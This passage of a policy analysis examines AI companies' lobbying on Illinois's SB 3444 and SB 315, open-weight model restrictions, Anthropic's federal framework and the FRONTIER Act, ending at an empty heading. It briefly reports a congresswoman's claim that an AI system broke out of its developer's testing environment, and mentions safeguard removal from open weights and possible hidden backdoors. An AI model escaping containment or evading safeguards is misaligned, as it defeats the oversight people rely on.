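The companies' federal lobbying budgets are small next to these sums. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, less than a sixth of what it gave Public First Action, and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and Anthropic nearly $2 million. OpenAI spent $1.2 million that quarter, its highest quarterly total so far. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million.

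The quarterly reports give a company's total spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies it contacted, but they do not divide the total by subject. Meta's $5.99 million also covered child safety, privacy and energy, so nobody outside the company knows how much it spent on AI rules, and any industry-wide figure for AI lobbying involves some guesswork. The reports also do not show which side a company took, as with ExxonMobil's filings on carbon pricing.

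State lobbying, such as the $200,000 that Anthropic spent in California on SB 53, appears only in state records. Election spending is reported to the Federal Election Commission, but the final recipients are harder to identify when the money passes through other companies. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

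## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield and a rival audit bill

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over some of the worst disasters their models could cause. In May it disowned that protection and endorsed a stricter bill that required outside audits. The stricter bill became law in July. The first bill shows how a company can gain from a law that appears to burden it.

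### What SB 3444 would have done

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill covered developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing to train.

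Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at the time of release. Recklessness roughly means ignoring a known serious risk, so the bill would have protected a developer that was merely careless.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about through the model either helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The text required the casualties or damage even in weapons cases, though some news reports treated weapons development as a critical harm in itself.

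Victims could therefore still have sued in many cases. The shield would not have applied to a disaster that injured 60 people, to a $2 billion cyberattack that human hackers directed with a model's help, or to the suits that families have brought over children's suicides after conversations with chatbots. Even after a critical harm, victims could have sued a developer that had been reckless, or anyone else at fault. But if a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist release a virus, the victims could have sued the developer only if fewer than 100 people were injured.

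The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests and precautions, which the developer chose. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety rules under the EU's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Lehane had proposed the same two routes to Newsom in August 2025, and OpenAI had already done both, so it would probably have qualified without doing anything new.

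### The case for the shield and against it

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and calling for a federal framework, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A company spokesperson said that approaches like this reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. That statement has a reasonable argument behind it, since a developer that could owe billions for a stranger's crime might hold back a useful model. Ball's proposed safe harbour rests on a similar concern, but it would require an outside body to certify the developer first.

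Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). He exaggerated the shield's scope, but not its strength where it applied. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind, and that SB 3444 set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

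Anthropic instead supported Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261. According to the Illinois General Assembly's official synopsis, *SB3261* (2026), the bill would have required safety and child-protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits of large frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. Cutinello reports that the bill covered frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot companies with at least $25 million.

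Anthropic's opposition to the shield is decent evidence of principle, because the shield would have covered Anthropic too. It also fits the company's 2024 argument to California legislators that liability after a disaster should replace much of SB 1047's enforcement before one. If Anthropic had made that argument only to escape regulation, it should have welcomed a bill that removed the liability as well. But experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so opposing it risked little and let Anthropic look better than its main competitor. The child-protection duties in SB 3261 would also probably have burdened OpenAI more than Anthropic, since many more minors use ChatGPT than Claude.

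### How a shield changes the burden test

In the burden test, a liability shield counts as part of the advocate's gain, *B*, because it removes a cost the company would otherwise expect to bear.

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe for which Illinois courts would make it pay $20 billion. Its expected liability is $20 million a year. One law requires safety reports that cost $5 million a year and in return protects the developer from 90% of that liability. The developer remains liable for the other 10%, which comes from cases where it was reckless or broke its own protocol. A second law requires the same reports plus a $2 million audit but has no liability shield.

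| | Yearly cost of duties | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Reports with a shield | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Reports and audits, no shield | $7 million | $20 million | $27 million |

The first law adds duties but leaves the developer $13 million a year better off, so a rent-seeker would support it and could truthfully claim to be asking for new duties. The second law costs the developer $7 million a year, so a rent-seeker would need some other reason to back it.

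These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. But the developer gains from the first law if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 3,600. If it already publishes the reports, it gains at any probability above zero. The shield would be worth less if courts were likely to reject such claims anyway.

The developer's savings come at the expense of victims, who would bear $18 million a year in expected losses. The shield also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $6 million a year and would halve the chance of the catastrophe. Without the shield, it saves the developer $10 million a year in expected liability, so it is worth taking. With the shield, it saves only $1 million, so a company that cares only about profit will skip it unless skipping it would count as reckless.

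### OpenAI disowns the shield

The bill provoked an outcry. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety, and that the company had been "silent" on the shield.

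This explanation is hard to accept, because without the shield SB 3444 would have done almost nothing. A developer had to publish a protocol to get the protection, but the bill set no penalty for not publishing one. Even the clause recognising EU and federal standards, which best fits Niedermeyer's account, was only another way to qualify for the shield. OpenAI may not have asked for every clause, but it can hardly have overlooked the bill's main effect.

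The withdrawal may still have been sincere. OpenAI put it in writing to the legislature considering the bill, which would make it awkward to ask for the same protection again. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law also proposed liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. But by May the criticism of the shield outweighed its likely value to OpenAI, and a purely self-interested company would have dropped it too. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

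### The audit law

In the same week as Niedermeyer's testimony, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which Transformer describes as a later version of SB 3261. Anthropic also supported SB 315. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in private talks on AI legislation. Edly-Allen said she moved from her earlier bill to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations, but did not say whose they were. SB 315 left out the child-protection duties, although Anthropic also backed a House bill that kept them.

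The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and imposes similar duties, including a requirement that large developers follow a published safety framework from 2028. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, as do its maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

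The main addition is a yearly audit, also starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules, but not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The law copies SB 53's definition of an incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not have to be reported in Illinois either.

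SB 315 and SB 3444 treat lawsuits very differently. Private citizens can't sue over a breach of SB 315, but it expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Someone injured by a careless developer can still sue for negligence, and a published audit might help their case by showing that the developer ignored its own precautions.

TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reports. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, also opposed the bill. Late in the process, legislators postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The clarifications responded to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic and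 the advocacy group Secure AI Project. They were probably not just an attempt to weaken the audits, since a group that wanted the audits had also raised concerns.

The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May, and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require yearly audits.

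OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is better evidence of principle than its support for California's audit laws that September, which came after those bills had passed. It endorsed SB 315 two weeks before the House vote, when Moore was unsure whether the two chambers would agree. The bill also regulated OpenAI directly and gave it no liability shield. Nathan Calvin, who has often fought OpenAI over state bills and whom the company subpoenaed in 2025, had expected it to ask Illinois to leave out the audits. He told Politico he was pleasantly surprised.

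The burden on OpenAI was small, however. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls the bill "not a particularly burdensome" one and takes the two companies' endorsements as a sign that they expected compliance to be manageable. The same applies to Anthropic, which had supported audits since April.

### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls its approach to the states *reverse federalism*. It encourages large states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national rule, instead of waiting for Congress to set one. Lehane set out the plan in a May 2026 interview, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, saying that laws in California, New York and Illinois could serve as templates for other states. By September OpenAI was enlarging its state policy team and had hired a Republican policy veteran to cover the Southeast, according to Axios'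 *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

On a favourable reading, the strategy raises the minimum standard for every state. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois then added audits. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits as one of three core elements that states should adopt, along with published safety frameworks and incident reports. That will make it harder for OpenAI to oppose audits elsewhere. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that stronger state laws also give safety advocates "a stronger hand to play" in negotiations over a federal law.

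The less favourable reading is that OpenAI wants to lock in a low standard before stricter ones spread. Lehane told Politico that regulation was coming in these states anyway and that the question was "what kind", which is close to the reasoning in Olney's letter about the railroads. He modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates considered those laws a gift to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. In his July post, Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond the core elements and against conducting highly technical reviews that he thought federal experts should handle.

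Illinois legislators had stricter options that spring. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would have let people sue developers over defective AI systems, as they can sue the maker of a faulty car. Another bill would have made chatbot companies strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, testified for it in May. A legislature that has just passed an AI safety law with industry support may feel less pressure to pass bills like these, though that does not show that OpenAI backed SB 315 to stop them.

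Both readings can be true, because a common standard strengthens the rules in lax states and limits them in strict ones. The readings imply different responses from OpenAI when a state wants to go further than Illinois, for example by requiring outside testing of the models themselves. A company that wanted to raise minimum requirements would be open to such a bill, while one that wanted to keep the standard where it is would call it policy creep. OpenAI's August request for a stronger SB 53 supports the first reading, and Lehane's July warning supports the second.

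OpenAI's stated reason does not show whether its support was principled or rent-seeking, because the company gave the same reason for both Illinois bills. Niedermeyer said SB 3444, the liability shield, would help bring state rules into line with emerging national standards. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said SB 315, which mandates audits, would help create "a de facto nationwide approach". Both statements are arguments for uniform rules, and they leave open how strict OpenAI wants those rules to be.

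## The dispute over rules for open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic have to obey the Illinois audit law they endorsed, but rules for open-weight models would mostly burden other companies. This is because OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, says the two companies want rules for open-weight models for that reason.

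### Why published weights matter

A company that runs its own model can cut off a customer who misuses it, or withdraw the model. It gives up both powers when it publishes the weights. Closed models also rely on classifiers, small AI models that screen requests and block suspicious ones. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifiers out, as Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) explains. Researchers have also shown that someone who has the weights can always get around the safeguards trained into the model.

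Open weights are also a cheap substitute for paid services, since any cloud company can offer the same model and compete on price. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. In a letter to the commerce secretary that month, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. Even if the true share is half that, closed developers are losing business to Chinese models.

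A rule that made open models scarcer could therefore be worth far more to Anthropic than it cost. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), so a 1% increase would add $650 million a year.

### Sacks's accusation and the replies

Sacks first made his accusation in October 2025, in response to a published speech by Anthropic's Jack Clark rather than over open weights. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish what they knew about job losses, mental health and misaligned systems. On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for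 the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks could point to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 five weeks earlier. The company had also nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending, to $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. But Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic had caused the wave of state regulation, and one company's endorsement can hardly explain about 1,000 bills.

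Clark called the attack "perplexing" (eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*). He told Sacks on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. A week later, Amodei published a longer reply. His main evidence was that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with lower revenue, that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that Anthropic gave up "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

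The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to crush start-ups with SB 53. The argument about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy Claude are mostly not the ones that could replace it, and a supplier can charge more when its customers have no alternative. Anthropic's refusal of Chinese business suggests that Amodei means what he says about China, though he did not give the amount and the refusal has little to do with state laws.

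Anthropic talks about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI. The Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in the companies' 2026 statements, and found five per 1,000 for Anthropic and Amodei but only 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman (Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026)). The count can't show whether the warnings are sincere. They may have hurt Anthropic's business, because critics say they helped provoke the government's June order barring foreigners from its two newest models, which Anthropic then took offline for everyone. If the warnings were a commercial strategy, it had backfired badly, and Amodei kept issuing them afterwards.

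### What the companies asked for in July 2026

After Kimi K3 appeared, Trump administration officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on these rivals, citing national security. In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), an unnamed source said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

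The two companies also wanted the government's planned reviews of new models to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Information. Some of those rivals replied that the government should concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. Both sides had a commercial reason for their position. After the government's interventions that summer, the two leaders wanted their competitors to face the same delays, which the competitors wanted to avoid.

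Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the opposition. On 24 July he shared Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. Start-ups told the White House that they relied heavily on Chinese models, and one founder predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies instantly (Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026)). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, objected that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

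Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on the website of Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that banning their use by American businesses would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation
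- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

Only the testing would apply equally to open and closed models. The chip controls would hold back Chinese developers and reduce Nvidia's sales. The crackdown on distillation would protect companies like Anthropic from having their models copied.

Amodei's denial and the New York Times report could both be accurate, because sanctions on a Chinese company for distillation would restrict a rival without banning open weights. Axios's source did describe requests for bans, but did not say which labs had made them. The consistency test cannot settle the matter without records of those meetings.

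### Checking two public positions

Microsoft lists OpenAI as a signatory, although Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after first staying out. The signatories opposed prohibiting open weights and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". But they did not mention China and accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the unlawful copying of closed models. So OpenAI could sign the letter and lobby against Moonshot without contradicting the text, though it would be working against many of the other signatories. The signature therefore commits OpenAI to little and is weak evidence of what it will lobby for.

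Anthropic's refusal to sign is more informative, because signing would have spared it much criticism. Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but he disputed the claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. The signatories' case is stronger for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw.

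Anthropic's other claim concerns state laws. Cesar Fernandez, who had spoken for Anthropic in Illinois, told WIRED that none of the legislation the company had endorsed specifically targeted open models. This is true of California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which cover developers based on compute and revenue, not on how they release their models. Axios's summary of the Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed mentions no special rule for open models, though the summary could have left one out. A law can still burden open developers more than others without naming them, as Meta feared SB 1047 would.

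### Anthropic's framework, clause by clause

In June 2026, a month before the dispute over Kimi K3, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a detailed proposal for federal rules. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These limits would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and surely to Meta because of its spending. They would exempt universities, nearly all start-ups and anyone who merely adapts a published model. DeepSeek-V3 would also have been exempt, because the compute threshold is the same as the EU's. In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The limits support his claim for small companies, but less clearly for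 well-funded challengers. WIRED names Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral as start-ups that could soon grow large enough to meet similar thresholds, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models.

The duties would affect open and closed developers differently:

| Clause | Anthropic | A large open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, model reports and a risk report every six months | Small cost, since it publishes similar documents | Similar duty, but more new work if it publishes little now |
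| Give independent evaluators access to the best models | Moderate cost, since evaluators can publish their disagreements | About the same |
| Protect weights from theft | High cost | Little cost for weights it is about to publish |
| Report unauthorised, malicious changes to weights | Rarely applies | Unclear, since anyone can alter a published model |
| Report distillation attacks through new channels | Helps protect its main product | Little benefit |
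| Restrict a model already in use, if the government requires it in an extreme case | Costly but possible | Impossible for copies other people hold |

The last clause, which matters most, is one option Anthropic offers legislators, along with fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation. An agency could act if an assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model might pass because its classifiers block dangerous requests, while an open model with the same abilities might fail. A cautious company would then keep its best weights private, and Anthropic would have one fewer competitor giving its models away.

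The same clause could also seriously harm Anthropic. Its models are among the most capable, so they would be among the first to fail, and the proposed fines would rise with global revenue. The framework also doesn't protect compliant developers from lawsuits. OpenAI's June blueprint was milder on this point because its evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Sacks warned in August that an AI regulator, which he called a "DMV for AI", would create long queues for approval, and Anthropic would have to wait in them too.

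How much Anthropic gains depends mostly on what happens to Chinese models. An American agency cannot easily fine Moonshot or make it submit to tests. If the framework bound only American developers, it would not affect Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and the burden test would suggest that Anthropic is sincere. But if the government also stopped American companies from using untested models, any Chinese developer that refused the tests would face a ban in practice. Amodei's argument against bans would apply to this one, since criminals would not obey it either. He wrote that testing would have to be global and that China might agree to it, but he did not say what should happen to an untested Chinese model in the meantime. His answer would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than another denial that it wants a ban.

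### Capability, method of release and country

A rule can apply to any model with a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or it can apply to models because their weights are open. The second kind would burden harmless open models and fail to cover dangerous closed ones, so a closed developer's support for it deserves much more suspicion. Amodei has publicly asked only for the first kind.

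In July 2026, a rule based on models' hacking ability would probably have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic before Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. But which companies the rule covered would depend largely on where the government set the threshold, so the lobbying over whether to review Meta and SpaceXAI mattered.

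There is also a respectable argument for testing open models more strictly than closed ones of equal ability. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model and the developer learns of the mistake a month later, a closed developer can withdraw the model that day, but an open model may do harm for years. An extra margin of safety before publishing weights would then be reasonable, even though it would help closed developers commercially. The signatories of the July letter acknowledged that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but added that outsiders can examine open models for flaws and that thieves can steal closed ones. A fair test would therefore examine open models with their safeguards removed and closed models under determined attack.

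Cotton proposed a rule based on country of origin. He wanted to stop federal contractors from using Chinese models, partly because the models might contain hidden backdoors, and to help American companies build open alternatives. Such a rule would benefit American developers of both open and closed models. It could be justified for defence software, but it would do nothing about a dangerous open model from an American company.

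### What the opponents gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it profits when more companies use those models. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. A market with many developers and cloud companies would make Nvidia less dependent on those two customers. The chip controls Amodei wants would also reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

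Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so free models hurt it less than they hurt companies that sell access to their models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that July that spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from control by a few companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). He may sincerely believe this, but Meta was also one of the lagging competitors that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to review. SpaceXAI was another, and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the letter.

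Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Google also sells closed models and has invested in Anthropic, so it has commercial interests on both sides of the dispute. Its signature is therefore somewhat better evidence of conviction than Nvidia's, although Google signed late and gave up little by signing.

Start-ups that build on other companies' models want those models to be cheap. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", and that Kimi K3 had done exceptionally well at design in early tests. Investors in these start-ups also benefit. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Atreides Management signed the letter. Atreides is the firm of Gavin Baker, whose criticism of Amodei on a podcast set off the August exchange with Sacks. While Sacks was advising the White House, Craft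 Ventures, which he co-founded, invested in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. He and the firm say they have sold many of their AI investments.

The opponents could be right about open weights despite these interests, just as Amodei could be right about biology despite Anthropic's revenue. But the interests mean that Nvidia or Replit gives up almost as little by opposing a ban as Anthropic does by supporting weight security. The opponents could give better evidence by saying which test results, if any, would persuade them that a developer should not publish a model's weights. The July letter called for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" but named no such result.

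## The federal bills of 2026 and Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's June 2026 framework was a policy paper that gave legislators several options on the most contested points. By the autumn the company had turned parts of it into a draft bill, which it circulated privately to congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. It was weaker in important ways than the framework, and weaker than a bill already before the House of Representatives. The leak is unusually direct evidence for the consistency test.

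### The bargain over preemption

Most of the serious proposals for a federal AI law involve the same trade. Companies accept national duties, and in return Congress preempts state laws on the same subjects. Companies get one set of rules, and supporters of regulation get duties that apply even in states that would never have passed any, but states can no longer set stricter rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, policy analysts warned in April 2026 that preemption could turn a federal law into a ceiling instead of a baseline.

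Preemption can make a law profitable for a company even if its duties are strict. Suppose state laws now cost a developer $10 million a year, and the developer expects a 50% chance that states will soon replace them with laws costing $100 million a year. Its expected cost is $55 million a year. A federal law that costs $30 million a year and displaces the state laws would save it an expected $25 million a year. A rent-seeker would therefore support that law, and could truthfully call it stricter than anything now in force. In the burden test, these savings count towards *B*, and they are largest when states are about to act.

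In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws without offering a federal standard in return. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision 99 to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed it. A second attempt that year also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

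In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law setting a national standard. It proposed evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A developer could sincerely endorse the requirements while expecting them to impose little burden on it for years.

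### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her to act. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covered much more than catastrophic risk. For example, it would have required companies to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

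On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The six sponsors were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. One of them, Erin Houchin, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

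The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years face the strictest duties, and must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to report at least every six months on whether their precautions are adequate.

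FRONTIER goes further than the state laws it would displace. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, an evaluator under the bill would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million a day.

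The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue one without warning the developer. The developer could ask for a hearing at the department, but until the Secretary made the order final, it could challenge the order in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. Final orders would last 90 days and be renewable. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

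FRONTIER's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out developers.

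Under the threshold test, FRONTIER would do little to protect incumbents, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. A well-funded challenger with little revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Some policy groups welcomed the bill because it allows methods to change. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, partly because it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praised the government's power to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose work proves unreliable.

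### How Anthropic's draft compares

Anthropic's draft has a similar structure, with outside evaluators, a federal power to block models, and preemption. The main differences below are based on the text of FRONTIER and published accounts of the draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Organisations that Commerce licenses after approving their methods and independence | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
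| Who pays the evaluator | The developer hires it; Commerce writes rules on funding and conflicts of interest | The developer may pay, if payment does not depend on the result |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Harm that justifies blocking | Present or impending risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk of the same size |
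| Role of the courts | Review of final orders, with deference to the Secretary | Decision on every question, without deference |
| State rules displaced | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | The same subjects, and state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Updating the rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safety |
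| Security and automated research | Frameworks must cover the security of model weights | Stronger security rules, and provisions on containment failures and automated AI research |

The two bills are more alike than some of the criticism suggests. They use the same figures for deaths and damage, and both let developers choose their evaluators. The most important differences are whether anyone checks the evaluators, who decides whether to block a model, and whether the rules can change without a new act of Congress.

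Letting developers choose their evaluators is more of a problem when evaluators don't need a licence. Suppose one evaluator charges $2 million for a thorough review and another charges $500,000 for a quick one. If both satisfy the law, a developer that wants a favourable report has good reason to hire the cheaper one. Under FRONTIER, Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it.

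### The criticism and the reply

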